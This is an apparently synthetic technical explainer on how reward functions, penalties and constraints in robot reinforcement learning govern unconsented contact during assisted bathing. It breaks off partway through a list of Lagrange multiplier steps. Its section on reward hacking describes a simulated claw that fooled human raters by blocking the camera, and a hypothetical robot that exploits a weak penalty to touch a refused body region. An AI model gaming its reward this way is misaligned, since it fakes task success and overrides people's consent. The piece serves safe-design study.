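# Reward specification for robots: completing tasks without unconsented contact

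## The problem: a robot that must touch people, but only as they allow

Reward specification means writing a numerical rule that defines what a learning robot should achieve. A rule for stacking boxes mostly has to describe the finished stack. If the robot bathes, dresses or feeds someone, the rule must also define which contact with that person's body is acceptable, which is harder than describing the finished task.

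A person in bed has asked a robot arm beside her to wipe her right arm with a washcloth. She does not mind if the robot's forearm rests lightly on her shoulder while it works, but she has not given it permission to touch her torso. *PrioriTouch* (Madan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar real case, in which a robot reaches over a person to wipe the upper arm and must keep its force on the torso and shoulder comfortable. That robot may press gently on the torso, but the person in this example has ruled out any contact there.

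### How a learning robot gets its instructions

Researchers often train such robots by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error scored by numbers. At each short time step, the robot observes part of the *state*, meaning where its joints are, where the person's body is, and what is touching what. It then takes an *action* and receives a *reward*, a single number set by a rule called the *reward function*. The robot's *policy*, usually a neural network, is its rule for choosing actions from what it observes. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total reward.

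*Assistive Gym* (Erickson, Gangaram et al., 2019) puts bed bathing into this form for a simulated robot. Each action slightly changes the arm's seven joint angles. The robot acts ten times a second, and one attempt lasts 200 steps, or 20 seconds. The reward rises as the washcloth tool nears the person and as it wipes off markers spaced 3 cm apart around their right arm. The paper lists observations that include the robot's joint angles, the positions of the person's wrist, elbow and shoulder, and the force at the tool. It does not list force along the rest of the robot's arm, so a policy trained on these observations would have to infer from geometry that the robot's forearm had come to rest on the person's torso.

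This setup is formally called a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which an action leads from one state to the next, a reward function, and a discount factor (explained below). The designer specifies what the agent should achieve, not how it should behave (Ding, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning*). This makes the method appealing, but it also causes the problem here, because nothing stops the robot from touching the torso unless someone accounts for the torso in the reward function.

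Suppose the designer writes

r = p − 0.4u − 5h

where p is the number of patches of arm that the robot cleans in that step, u is 1 if any part of the robot touches the torso and 0 otherwise, and h is 1 if the force anywhere on the body passes a safety limit. Resting on the shoulder costs nothing. The numbers are invented, but the shape is typical.

A *trajectory* is one whole sequence of states and actions, and its *return* is the sum of its rewards, with later ones shrunk by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1:

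G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The robot could follow either of two five-step trajectories. In the first, it spends two steps moving around the torso and then cleans three patches. In the second, it reaches straight across and leans on the torso for the first step while it cleans the first patch. It then cleans two more patches and waits. Neither trajectory comes near the force limit.

| Trajectory | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Return, γ = 0.9 | Return, γ = 1 |
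|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around the torso | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.20 | 3.00 |
| Across the torso | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.31 | 2.60 |

Both robots clean the same three patches. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the one that leaned on the torso scores higher, because it finished sooner and the penalty for contact was only 0.4. With no discounting, the other robot scores higher. The discount factor and the contact penalty together determined whether finishing sooner justified touching the torso. The designer never decided on that trade-off, and may have chosen the two numbers at different times for different reasons.

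*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) makes the general point that a reward function and a discount factor together rank both trajectories and gambles over outcomes. In its toy example, where the possible outcomes are success, idling and a crash, a policy that sometimes succeeds and sometimes crashes ranks above one that idles. Likewise, a bathing robot with a high expected return may still lean on the person's torso in a few baths out of a hundred.

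### Four kinds of contact

The example contains contact of four kinds, and much of the confusion in this area comes from treating them as one or two.

- Contact that the task requires. The cloth has to press on the arm, or the arm stays dirty.
- Contact that is incidental but permitted, such as the robot's forearm resting lightly on the shoulder.
- Contact that is unpermitted and harmless. The forearm brushes the torso with a force of a few newtons (one newton is roughly the weight of a small apple). It leaves no pain and no mark, and she did not allow it.
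- Injurious contact, meaning enough force to hurt or damage, wherever it lands. Pressing too hard on the very arm that she asked the robot to wipe belongs here.

Unconsented contact is contact that the robot makes with a person's body without that person's valid and current permission, whether or not it hurts. The harmless brush against the torso is unconsented. Injurious contact is also unconsented in nearly every case, since permission to wipe an arm is not permission to bruise it. To tell permitted contact from unconsented contact, the robot needs a *permission state*, a record of which contact the person now allows, by body part, purpose and time. In her case, the robot may wipe her arm now and rest lightly on her shoulder while the wiping lasts, but it may not touch her torso. Even a good record simplifies, because consent to a robot also involves closeness, gaze and moral norms. *Consent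 Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that standard models of informed consent leave these out.

Two simple rules suggest themselves, and neither works.

The first is to avoid all contact. Taken literally, this forbids wiping, so a designer would exempt the washcloth. The rule would still forbid holding the person steady, which is the firmest and perhaps most necessary contact in bathing. In *High Fidelity Capture, Reconstruction, and Transfer of Human Demonstrations for Robot-Assisted Bathing*, Lakshmipathy, King and colleagues (2026) recorded three trained clinicians wearing pressure-sensing gloves as they bathed six volunteers. When the clinicians used both hands, most of the high pressure readings came from the hand that held the person steady, not from the hand that wiped. In one recorded stroke up the back, the other hand braces the left shoulder. Robots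 need this kind of contact too. In *Manip4Care* (2025), one robot lifts the patient's limb and holds it in place while another wipes it.

A milder version of the rule, to press as little as possible, can also keep a robot from finishing its task. *A Physics-Consistent Benchmark for Contact-Rich Human-Robot Interaction in Assistive Care* (He, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested robot controllers on touching, pushing and scrubbing a simulated patient with soft tissue and movable joints. One controller, VoxPoser, plans movements from three-dimensional maps that a language model helps to draw. It was very gentle, with a median peak force of 1.46 newtons. In 60 runs on the forearm, it reached the forearm 57 times but completed the task only 20 times. Its completion rate across all tasks was 27.9%. Its motion was often too weak to push or scrub anything.

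The other simple rule, and the usual approach in robot safety, is to limit force. This does catch some failures. A scripted controller in the same benchmark finished 102 of its 140 runs, always on the correct body region, but exceeded the force ceiling in 23 of those 102. However, a force ceiling doesn't restrict where the robot touches someone. He and colleagues also tested π0.5, a general-purpose model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements, without retraining it for care. It made measurable contact in 30 of 140 runs, always on the wrong part of the body, with a median peak force of 15.39 newtons. The benchmark's ceilings, which its designers set at 35% of published pain thresholds, are 35 newtons for the forearm and upper arm and 21 for the abdomen. Even the strictest of these, applied alone, would have allowed at least half of the wrong-place contacts. Because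 the model wasn't retrained for care, this result doesn't indicate how often a properly trained robot would touch the wrong place, but it does show that a force limit can't detect gentle contact there.

Refusal could be written as a very low force limit, and *PrioriTouch* comes close to this. Madan and colleagues give each body part a comfort threshold and penalize the robot only for force above it. They compute the initial thresholds from pain data and from a survey of where people would accept a robot's touch, so a region that almost nobody chose gets a threshold close to zero. But the woman in the bed may accept more or less touch than the surveyed population. During the bath she can report discomfort, which the system turns into one of four signals for a body part: a large or small decrease in force, or a large or small increase. None of these signals means "not there at all". The controller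 also regulates force on a body part once contact exists, which is too late if she has refused touch there.

### Three places to put the rule

Suppose the designer now has a permission state and wants the robot to respect it. The rule can go in three places.

A *weighted penalty*, such as the 0.4u in the reward above, is a term for unwanted contact that is multiplied by a fixed number and subtracted from the task reward. It is easy to write and needs no special training algorithm. *Assistive Gym* uses penalties of this kind, including one with a weight of 0.01 for force applied away from the place where the person needs help. As described, that penalty does not distinguish between a shoulder and a torso. The table shows the weakness of weighted penalties, which is that the robot can still increase its total reward by touching the torso if doing so raises the task reward by more than the penalty.

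A *hard constraint* removes torso contact from the reward sum and limits it separately. The policy must satisfy that limit before its task reward counts, so cleaning more skin cannot make up for a violation. In the most common formal version, the constrained Markov decision process, the designer sets an upper limit on the expected value of each constrained quantity.

A *runtime filter* is a separate check between the policy and the motors that runs while the robot operates, however the policy was trained. It alters or blocks commanded movements that the person hasn't allowed, such as one that would bring the robot's forearm down on their torso. To do this, it needs current information about where the torso is and what the person allows.

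### Reward hacking, accidents and broken hardware

When a robot touches someone it should not have touched, the right fix depends on the cause. One possible cause is *reward hacking*, which Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of firsthand anecdotes from machine learning, as an agent discovering an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. Reward hacking can take two overlapping forms. In one, the reward itself is flawed, and the agent scores well through behaviour that the rule allows but the designer did not want. In the other, the reward is reasonable, but a gap in the training environment, such as a simulator bug, lets the agent skip the task.

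In 2017, researchers trained a simulated claw to grasp objects by having people watch video clips from a single camera and pick the better attempt. The claw learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge. A bathing robot could similarly be rewarded for holding a cloth in front of a person's arm if this looked like wiping on camera.

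The robot in the table that leaned across the person's torso is a less obvious case. If the designer meant the torso to be off limits, this is reward hacking caused by a flawed reward, because the robot followed the scoring rule exactly and did what nobody wanted. If the designer was willing to accept a brief touch in exchange for speed, the robot did as intended, and the fault lies in a design that let contact the person had refused be traded for speed.

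Contact can also be accidental, as when the person coughs and rolls toward the robot, and her side touches its forearm. The robot gets no reward for this contact, and training did not favour it. Better sensing or a faster retreat might help, but rewriting the reward may have no effect.

Hardware and control failures can look like reward hacking. Lakshmipathy and colleagues had a soft robotic hand replay a clinician's back-washing strokes on a mannequin, with a controller that pushed inward whenever the measured pressure fell below the clinician's. Friction sometimes curled the fingers under, and the curled hand could not produce the target pressure, so the controller could keep driving the arm further into the mannequin. A robot that hacks its reward might also push into a body to reach a target number, but this controller was not maximising a reward and had not learned the behaviour as a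 way to score. The team added a time limit on pressure targets that the hand failed to reach, and suggested extra tendons to straighten the fingers.

### What the different kinds of evidence can show

Seven kinds of evidence bear on whether any of these rules works. Mathematical results are the most general. They establish what a penalty or constraint guarantees for every robot that meets the assumptions, but not whether a given robot's sensors meet them. Legal and ethical analysis addresses the earlier question of what the permission state must contain and who may change it. Studies of people touched by robots measure both what contact people accept and what contact hurts, because a person may accept contact that hurts or refuse contact that doesn't.

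Simulation allows thousands of attempts that nobody would risk on a person, so it gives the cleanest comparisons between reward rules, but a simulated patient has only the wishes the programmer supplies. Trials on physical robots also test the sensing and mechanics, but usually on few people, and often not on those who need care. The eight participants in the *PrioriTouch* bathing trial, for example, had no visible mobility limitations. Experiments with deliberately or accidentally flawed rewards can prove that a policy will find a loophole, but they don't measure how common such loopholes are in care robots. Case reports establish that something has happened on a real machine, but they rarely include how many hours passed without incident.

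There is also less evidence about the parts of the body where people are most likely to refuse touch. In the *PrioriTouch* survey, people rarely chose the buttocks or genitals as places where a robot might touch them. Lakshmipathy and colleagues have no recordings of the chest or pelvis because ethics-board restrictions excluded those regions.

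## Theory of weighted penalties: what a price on contact guarantees

The weight on the penalty for unconsented contact determines how much risk of such contact the reward for finishing a task can outweigh.

### The weight as an exchange rate

Suppose that a finished bath earns 10, that unconsented contact costs w, and that staying away from the bed earns 0. Let q be the probability that an attempt includes unconsented contact. If the robot finishes the bath whether or not it touches the person, the expected return of an attempt is

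10 − wq

which is positive whenever q is below 10/w. The robot therefore attempts the bath below that probability and declines above it. With w = 1,000 the cut-off is 0.01, or one bath in a hundred. With w = 10,000 it is one in a thousand.

A care home that gives 50 baths a day gives 18,250 a year. A robot just under the cut-off would make unconsented contact in about 180 of them at the lower weight and about 18 at the higher one. A larger weight makes such contact rarer, but no finite weight brings the cut-off to zero.

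Only the ratio between the task reward and the contact penalty matters. If someone raises the reward for a finished bath from 10 to 100, the robot will accept ten times as much risk, even though the contact penalty is the same. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) similarly criticizes collision penalties for self-driving cars as hard to interpret, because their effect depends on the size of the other reward terms.

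The same exchange rate determines how the robot does the bath. Suppose a direct reach saves time worth 0.5 and raises the probability of contact by 0.0004. At w = 1,000, the added risk carries an expected penalty of 0.4, so the robot reaches directly. At w = 10,000, the expected penalty is 4, so the robot takes a longer path.

In the bathing example from the previous section, the robot received a reward of 3 for cleaning three patches and a penalty of 0.4 for one step of torso contact. Without discounting, the cut-off is 3/0.4 = 7.5. Since a probability can't exceed 1, the robot would start the bath even if it were certain to touch the torso.

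A finite penalty isn't a mistake in itself, because no robot that works within centimetres of a body can bring q to exactly zero, and a rule against any nonzero risk would stop it from working at all. But the penalty's weight implies a tolerated rate of unconsented contact, which the designer may never have calculated and the person in the bed has not agreed to.

### An audit of driving rewards

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, did this kind of calculation for published self-driving car rewards. They reviewed 19 papers and studied ten closely, often writing to the authors for missing details. For each reward, they estimated the return in three cases: the car reaches its destination, drives well until it crashes halfway, or stays parked. A crash appeared impossible in one of the ten tasks, which left nine.

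Seven of the nine rewards gave the crash a higher return than the parked car. In one, driving at 5 metres per second earned 5 points every tenth of a second and a collision subtracted 10, so a crash cancelled two-tenths of a second of driving. The drive with the crash returned 601.5 and the parked car −50. In the reward published with the driving simulator CARLA, as Knox and colleagues describe it, the penalty for total collision damage equalled the reward for moving forward 0.02 millimetres.

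For the other two rewards, the team looked for the point of indifference. This is the success probability s at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

G(parked) = s · G(success) + (1 − s) · G(crash)

One of the two rewarded crossing intersections, giving 1 for success, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for each fifth of a second. The returns were −1 for staying parked, 0.8 for a successful crossing and −10.1 for a crash, so s = 9.1/10.9, or about 0.835, which is roughly five successful crossings per crash. Each crossing is about 20 metres long, so a car that crashed every 0.11 km would earn the same average return by driving as by staying parked.

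The other reward, from a system called LeTS-Drive, had a much larger penalty, about 2,300 for a crash at its average speed, but its indifference point was still only 1.02 km per collision. (The printed return for this crash, −515.71, is a misprint. The penalty formula gives about −2,342, which fits the published result.) Knox and colleagues estimate that a car at this point would crash 2,000 times as often as drunk drivers aged 16 and 17 in the United States. No reward in the audit had an indifference point with a lower crash rate than those drivers have.

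These figures rest on assumed speeds and route lengths, and one of the nine tasks was a racing video game, but the gaps are too wide for these details to explain. A likelier explanation is how researchers chose the weights. Eight groups described their process to the auditors, and all eight had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the trained car drove satisfactorily. A weight chosen this way reflects what made training work, which may have little to do with how many crashes anyone would accept.

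An audit of a bathing robot would need a different standard from one for driving. Almost everyone would rather leave a car parked than have it crash, and crash statistics roughly show how much risk society tolerates. But the person in the bed has to decide whether a bath in which the robot brushes their torso once is better than no bath, and two people may decide differently.

Later work has not repeated the count. Abouelazm and colleagues found that most of the driving rewards they reviewed simply add their terms together, and that others use hand-tuned weights. They found no comprehensive framework for validating a reward beyond the manual checks by Knox and colleagues, which they consider impractical in a domain as complex as driving. Low collision penalties still appear. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) uses a reward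 with 25 for arriving, −10 for hitting a vehicle, and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, the same as for leaving the road. Counting only those terms, setting out has a higher expected reward than staying parked unless the chance of hitting a pedestrian or cyclist is at least 25/40, or 62.5%. This calculation doesn't describe how the finished system drives, because safe reinforcement learning methods often control risk outside the reward.

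Newer tools try to get the exchange rate from people. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* offers a metric for how closely a reward's ranking of outcomes matches a person's. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) fit the weights by asking a person to choose between two hypothetical trajectories, then discarding every set of weights inconsistent with the answer. Each question is meant to halve the number of sets that remain.

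This would at least let the person set the exchange rate, but it cannot represent a flat refusal. If she rejects torso contact no matter how much quicker or cleaner the bath would be, each answer lowers the task's weight relative to the weight on contact. Only a task weight of zero is consistent with every answer she could give.

### When a finite penalty is enough

Two mathematical results show that a finite penalty can rule out violations altogether, which seems to contradict the exchange-rate argument. Both results depend on the assumption that every action has one definite outcome. If q in the bathing example can only be 0 or 1, any w above 10 is enough, because the robot never faces a small risk that is worth taking.

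Delay remains a difficulty, because a robot that has moved its arm too fast to avoid contact can keep earning reward until the contact happens. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) address this in *Safe Value Functions* by separating the states from which the robot can avoid failure forever, called the viability kernel, from the doomed states, where failure is unavoidable. They assume that a doomed robot fails within some maximum time, so it can collect only a limited amount of reward before it receives the penalty. A large enough penalty therefore makes every doomed state worth less than every safe one, and the optimal policy never leaves the safe states.

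The proof also shows that larger penalties do no harm. Once the optimal policy never fails, it never incurs the penalty, so raising the penalty doesn't change the policy's return.

In one of their examples, a robot drives along a shelf. It loses 1 point per unit of time until it reaches the far end, and it earns 1 point per unit of time while falling off the near end. If the robot discounts the future over about one unit of time and the fall takes one unit, a penalty above about 4.4 for hitting the ground keeps it on the shelf. If the fall takes five units, the penalty must exceed about 295, because discounting shrinks a penalty that far in the future to almost nothing.

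*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) gives a bound under three assumptions. The reward at each step lies between r_min and r_max. An unsafe action leads to a violation within H steps, whatever the robot does next. After a violation, the robot receives −C at every step forever.

At best, an unsafe action earns r_max for H steps before the penalties begin. Its discounted return is then

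[r_max(1 − γᴴ) − Cγᴴ] / (1 − γ)

At worst, a safe action earns r_min forever, which comes to r_min/(1 − γ). The safe action is certain to rank higher if the first quantity is smaller than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − γ and rearranging gives

C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the discount factor is 0.99, and the violation occurs after 100 steps, then C must exceed 1/0.366 − 1, or about 1.73, because 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.366. This penalty applies at every later step, so the penalties add up to about 173 when discounted to the moment of the violation. The maximum reward at every step forever, discounted the same way, would add up to only 100.

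The table applies the same formula to other cases, again with rewards between 0 and 1.

| Discount factor | Steps to violation | Penalty per step must exceed | Total at the moment of violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10 | 0.11 | 11 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1.73 | 173 |
| 0.99 | 500 | 151 | 15,100 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 37,600 | 3​76,000 |

At ten actions a second, 100 steps last ten seconds. A slow-moving arm can usually stop much sooner than that, so contact rarely becomes unavoidable so far in advance. The first row is therefore probably closest to a bathing robot's situation. The last row covers a robot that heavily discounts the future and can delay the violation for a long time.

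The penalty needed also depends on the rest of the reward. In another example from *Safe Value Functions*, a simulated satellite has to hold a certain orbit. When it earned reward only for being at the right height and at rest, any positive penalty kept it from crashing or drifting out of range. When it earned the same reward for being near the right height at any speed, the penalty had to be 111, because the satellite could earn reward even after crashing or drifting out of range had become unavoidable.

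### Whether a brief touch meets the assumptions

Both proofs treat a violation as permanent, but a robot that brushes against the torso can lift its forearm, continue washing and keep collecting reward. Massiani and colleagues note that their result still holds when the robot can recover from a violation, though with a higher threshold, because discounting limits the reward it can collect afterwards.

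The argument of Thomas and colleagues, adapted in the same way, shows how much higher. Suppose the robot pays a single penalty P for the touch and can then collect the maximum reward forever. To be sure of ruling out the touch, P must exceed

(r_max − r_min) / [γᴴ(1 − γ)]

In the worked case this is 273, the earlier 173 plus the 100 that the robot can still earn. A designer might instead apply the 1.73 penalty from the original formula only while the touch lasts. The total penalty for a one-step touch would then be 1.73, less than a hundredth of what the guarantee requires.

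Some rewards let a robot carry on after a collision. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) simulates a robot arm reaching for a goal among pillars that it can pass straight through. The reward subtracts 0.2 for each step inside a pillar and 0.05 for every step, wherever the arm is. One step of contact therefore adds the same penalty as four steps of delay, even before counting a further penalty for distance from the goal. If the pillar were a person, a long enough detour would be penalized more than going through them.

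The assumption that each action has a definite outcome fails more seriously. A person can cough, shiver or roll over, so an arm movement that was harmless a minute ago can end in contact. Massiani and colleagues expect their result to carry over to uncertain systems if there are states from which the robot can stay safe whatever happens. There may be no such states within reach of someone who can move freely. In that case, they expect penalties to harm performance and recommend a limit on risk instead.

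Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension to uncertain outcomes in an appendix. They count an action as unsafe if it leads to a violation with probability at least a, even when the robot behaves as safely as possible afterwards. They also assume that such an action leads to a violation within H steps with probability at least b. The penalty they derive has bγᴴ − a in its denominator, so it makes sense only if bγᴴ is larger than a. But they also state that b cannot exceed a, in which case no positive penalty meets the condition. The argument works only if there is a gap just above the threshold a where no action's risk lies. Contact risks that vary smoothly with distance and speed leave no such gap, so the exchange rate of 10/w applies again.

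Both proofs also require the robot to have a safe alternative, such as pulling its arm back, and sometimes it has none. Suppose the robot is holding up a person's forearm to wash beneath it when she tells it to stop. Her permission has ended, but the robot needs a second or two to lower her arm, so every option involves some contact without permission. The theorems guarantee nothing in this case. With a penalty for each moment of contact, the robot would even score better by dropping her arm than by lowering it.

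Adjusting the penalty weight may not let a designer choose how much risk remains. *Safe Value Functions* gives a small example in which a robot can stay where it is or take a risky action that earns a reward of 1 and leads to failure. The designer will allow the risky action one time in ten. If the robot takes it with probability θ, the penalised return is proportional to θ(1 − 0.1P), where P is the penalty. The robot does best by always taking the risk when P is below 10 and by never taking it when P is above 10. At exactly 10, every value of θ gives the same return, so the penalty does not hold the robot to one in ten. Methods that set a budget for risk address this problem directly.

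### Policies that act partly at random

Many robots learn with algorithms that reward randomness, because a robot that varies its actions explores more. A popular one, soft actor-critic, maximises the expected return plus α times the policy's *entropy*, where α is called the temperature and entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices. The resulting policy picks each action with probability proportional to e^(value/α), where the value is the robot's expected long-run gain after that action.

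Since this expression is never zero, every action has a nonzero probability, including those that lead to unconsented contact. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, conclude that no finite penalty reproduces the constrained problem exactly once the robot is rewarded for randomness. A large enough penalty can reduce the probability of each unsafe action below any chosen positive level, but never to zero.

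Suppose a robot repeatedly chooses between a safe action and an unsafe one, and the penalty makes the unsafe action's value 10 lower than the safe one's. At a temperature of 1, the robot picks the unsafe action about once in 22,000 choices, or once every 37 minutes at ten choices a second. At a temperature of 2, it does so about once in 150 choices, or every 15 seconds, and the gap in value would have to double to return to the original rate. In experiments on a grid with a cliff, raising the temperature likewise eventually overcame any fixed penalty.

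A finite penalty makes the trained robot safe again if it always takes its most likely action instead of drawing one at random. This result also covers failures from which the robot recovers, so it suits a brief touch better than the proofs that treat failure as permanent. It still assumes that each action has only one possible outcome.

Randomness during training can also help. A robot rewarded for keeping many actions available tends to avoid places where many actions would be unsafe, so it keeps its distance from the cliff. When the team trained a simulated pendulum and a one-legged hopper at higher temperatures and then disturbed their movements, the most likely actions withstood more disturbance. But performance fell. The hopper moved more slowly, and in some training runs at high temperatures it stood still, collecting the reward for staying upright.

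### Penalties too large to learn from

The result that larger penalties never harm the optimal policy describes what a perfect optimiser would find. A robot has to find its policy by trial and error, so this result alone doesn't justify choosing an enormous penalty.

Early in training, a bathing robot might make unconsented contact in one of every five attempts. At w = 10,000, each attempt has an expected return of 10 − 2,000 = −1,990, while standing still returns 0. The robot therefore learns to stand still and doesn't get the practice that could have brought its contact rate down to one in 10,000, where each bath would return 9. At w = 40, the same robot has an expected return of 10 − 8 = 2 and keeps practising, but after training it will still accept contact in up to a quarter of its baths.

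Knox and colleagues discuss this as an objection to demanding human-level safety from a reward. They suggest starting with an already competent policy, or with a low weight and raising it to its true value as the robot improves. Lagrange multiplier methods also change the weight during training, using a rule tied to a stated limit.

Standing still can also be the right choice. A robot that cannot get its contact rate below what the person accepts shouldn't start the bath, just as people sometimes refuse to drive in severe weather. But a robot that gave up too early looks the same, so a designer has to find out whether training missed a safer way to do the task.

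Thomas and colleagues measured a milder version of the problem. Their algorithm learns to predict the effects of its actions up to ten steps ahead and sets the penalty from the formula above, using the rewards seen so far. On four simulated walking and running robots, where a violation meant falling over or hitting the head on the ground, it matched or beat several established safe-learning methods with a fraction of the violations. When the researchers fixed the penalty by hand, larger values led to substantially fewer violations but slower learning.

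Treating collisions more harshly can produce more of them. In preliminary runs for *Positive Safety Margins*, each collision ended the attempt. Without an extra reward term that steered the arm away from the pillars, the policy ended up colliding in 100% of attempts. A plausible reason is that the arm lost points at most steps, so it lost fewer in total by colliding early. The researchers instead let the arm continue after a collision, which made training workable but left only the low penalty described above for hitting the pillars.

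Very large penalties also make it harder for a neural network to estimate how good each state is. The same network has to represent a loss of 10,000 for touching the torso and a difference of 0.1 between two washing strokes, and an error that is tiny relative to the first number can exceed the second. The 2021 paper by Massiani and colleagues therefore suggests using the smallest penalty that is large enough, although designers usually cannot calculate it. The paper also cites a benchmark in which simple penalties satisfied safety constraints and outperformed a specialised constrained algorithm, so the approach can work well in practice. But its proof treats the values of safe and doomed states as independent, and in a neural network a change to one can shift the other. The paper leaves open whether any finite penalty guarantees safety for such a network.

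## Theory of hard constraints: budgets, strict priorities and runtime filters

A hard constraint limits unconsented contact instead of penalizing it in the reward. How well this protects the person in the bed depends on what the limit applies to: the average contact over many baths, the chance of any contact in one bath, or the contact at each moment.

### The constrained Markov decision process

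The constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, adds one or more *costs* to an ordinary decision process. A cost is a second number attached to each step, such as 1 if the robot's forearm touches the torso and 0 if it doesn't. The designer gives each cost a budget d, and training looks for the policy that

maximises E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)]

subject to E[Σ γᵗ cᵢ(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ dᵢ for every cost i

Here sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, and E is the average over everything left to chance, including how each bath begins, how the person moves and any randomness in the policy. The reward doesn't appear in the second line, so raising the reward for a finished bath leaves a budget unchanged, though it would weaken a weighted penalty.

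*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven common ways to write the constraint. The expected-cost budget above is one of the most popular, partly because the cost has the same mathematical form as the reward.

### Limits on the average, on the chance and on each step

Suppose three robots give baths of 200 steps, or 20 seconds, to a person who has refused torso contact.

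| Robot | Torso contact | Average contact steps per bath | Chance of any contact in a bath |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | One step in 10% of baths | 0.1 | 10% |
| B | Ten steps in 1% of baths | 0.1 | 1% |
| C | None | 0 | 0% |

Without discounting, an expected-cost budget of 0.1 admits all three. The limit P(any contact during the bath) ≤ 1% admits B and C. Requiring zero contact at every step, with probability 1, admits only C. A and B have the same expected cost, though some people might prefer a rare touch that lasts a full second to frequent brief ones, and others the reverse.

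A limit at every step suits force better than a budget on total force, which would allow one hard push if the rest of the bath were gentle. Wachi and colleagues also describe a version whose threshold changes from step to step, as a speed limit does along a road. This could represent permission that ends at a known time. If the person may withdraw permission at any moment, the robot has to observe the change, so the state must include whether the person currently gives permission.

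Limits on probability are hard to train on directly. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found that scoring a whole attempt as simply safe or unsafe tended to stall learning, so they charged a cost for each unsafe step instead. This works because a bath with any contact has at least one contact step, and therefore

P(any contact) ≤ E[number of contact steps]

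An average of at most 0.01 contact steps guarantees that the chance of any contact is at most 1%. The reverse does not hold, since Robot B meets the 1% limit with an average ten times the 0.01 budget.

Discounting weakens the guarantee because contact late in the bath counts for less. At γ = 0.99, a touch on the last of 200 steps counts 0.135 times as much as a touch on the first. If the designer spreads a 1% budget evenly over the steps and discounts it in the same way, the formula that Mestres and colleagues derive guarantees only that the chance of contact is at most 3.2%. A robot that touched the person only on the final step could reach that limit. Dividing the budget by 3.2 restores the 1% limit.

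### Contact up to the limit is free

In the two trajectories from the first section, the robot either moves around the torso or leans across it. With no penalty for contact and γ = 0.9, moving around returns 2.20 and leaning across returns 2.71. If the budget is 0.1 contact steps per bath, the best policy leans on the person in one bath out of ten, because each lean adds 0.51 to the return and is not penalized within the budget.

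A weighted penalty discourages every contact, including the first. In this example, the robot never leans if the weight is above 0.51 and leans every time if it is below. A designer who thinks of 0.1 as a safety allowance for accidents should therefore expect the robot to use all of it on deliberate contact.

To lean in one bath out of ten, the robot has to choose at random. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) shows that the best policy in a CMDP may have to randomise, and that how often it takes the risky action may depend on where its attempts begin. In the paper's two-state example, moving from left to right earns reward but uses up the constraint budget, while an attempt that begins on the right adds to that budget. The best policy makes the move in a quarter of the attempts that begin on the left if 80% of all attempts begin there, and in two-thirds of them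 if 60% do.

The same thing can happen in a care home. Suppose half the residents lie so that the robot never needs to reach across them. An average budget of 0.1 then allows the robot to lean on each of the others in one bath out of five. So how often it touches one resident without permission depends on how the others lie in bed. Separate budgets for each resident would prevent this, but the robot would still choose at random. Szepesvári notes that random decisions are hard to defend where people expect accountability and explanations.

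### A budget of zero

A budget of zero is a special case because it forbids contact *almost surely*, meaning with probability 1. If a cost is never negative and its average is zero, every outcome with a positive probability must have zero cost, because there are no negative costs to offset a positive one. Limits of zero on the average cost, the chance of contact and the cost at each step are therefore equivalent. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) uses this equivalence in a proof.

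A zero budget does not rule out contact if the designer allows negative costs. Suppose each contact-free step has a cost of -0.001, perhaps to encourage the robot to keep its distance. Over a 200-step bath these costs total about -0.2, so the robot can make a one-step touch in roughly one bath out of five and still meet the zero budget on average.

With a true zero budget, the designer can simply delete actions. Castellano and colleagues compute a number k for each action in each state. It is the smallest number of contacts that the robot must be allowed if it takes that action and then behaves as carefully as possible. It satisfies

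k(s, a) = max over possible next states s′ of [contact(s, a, s′) + min over next actions a′ of k(s′, a′)]

where contact(s, a, s′) is 1 if that transition can involve contact and 0 otherwise. The algorithm starts with k = 0 everywhere and applies the rule until the numbers settle. With a zero budget, the safe policies are exactly those that never choose an action whose k is 1 or more. The robot can then learn to clean using only the remaining actions, which leaves it less to explore.

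The formula uses the worst possible next state, regardless of its probability. If the robot's forearm is 2 cm above the person's torso and she might cough, k is at least 1, however rarely she coughs. Near someone who can move freely, deleting actions by this rule may leave only those that keep the robot away from the bed.

A positive limit that must hold in every bath, such as "never more than two touches", requires memory. In a small example by Castellano and colleagues, an agent can go left, collecting reward and damage, or go right and finish. The best policy goes left exactly as often as the limit allows and then goes right, so it has to keep count. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (2021) calls the zero-damage version the flawless setting and the version that allows some damage the relaxed setting. When a person has refused contact, only the flawless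 setting matches what they asked for.

### Adjusting the penalty during training

Many algorithms for CMDPs use a *Lagrange multiplier*, written λ, which is a penalty weight that training adjusts until the policy meets the budget. In outline, they work like this:

1. Start with some value of λ, often 0.
2. Train the policy on the combined reward r − λc.
3. Run the policy and measure its average cost, C.
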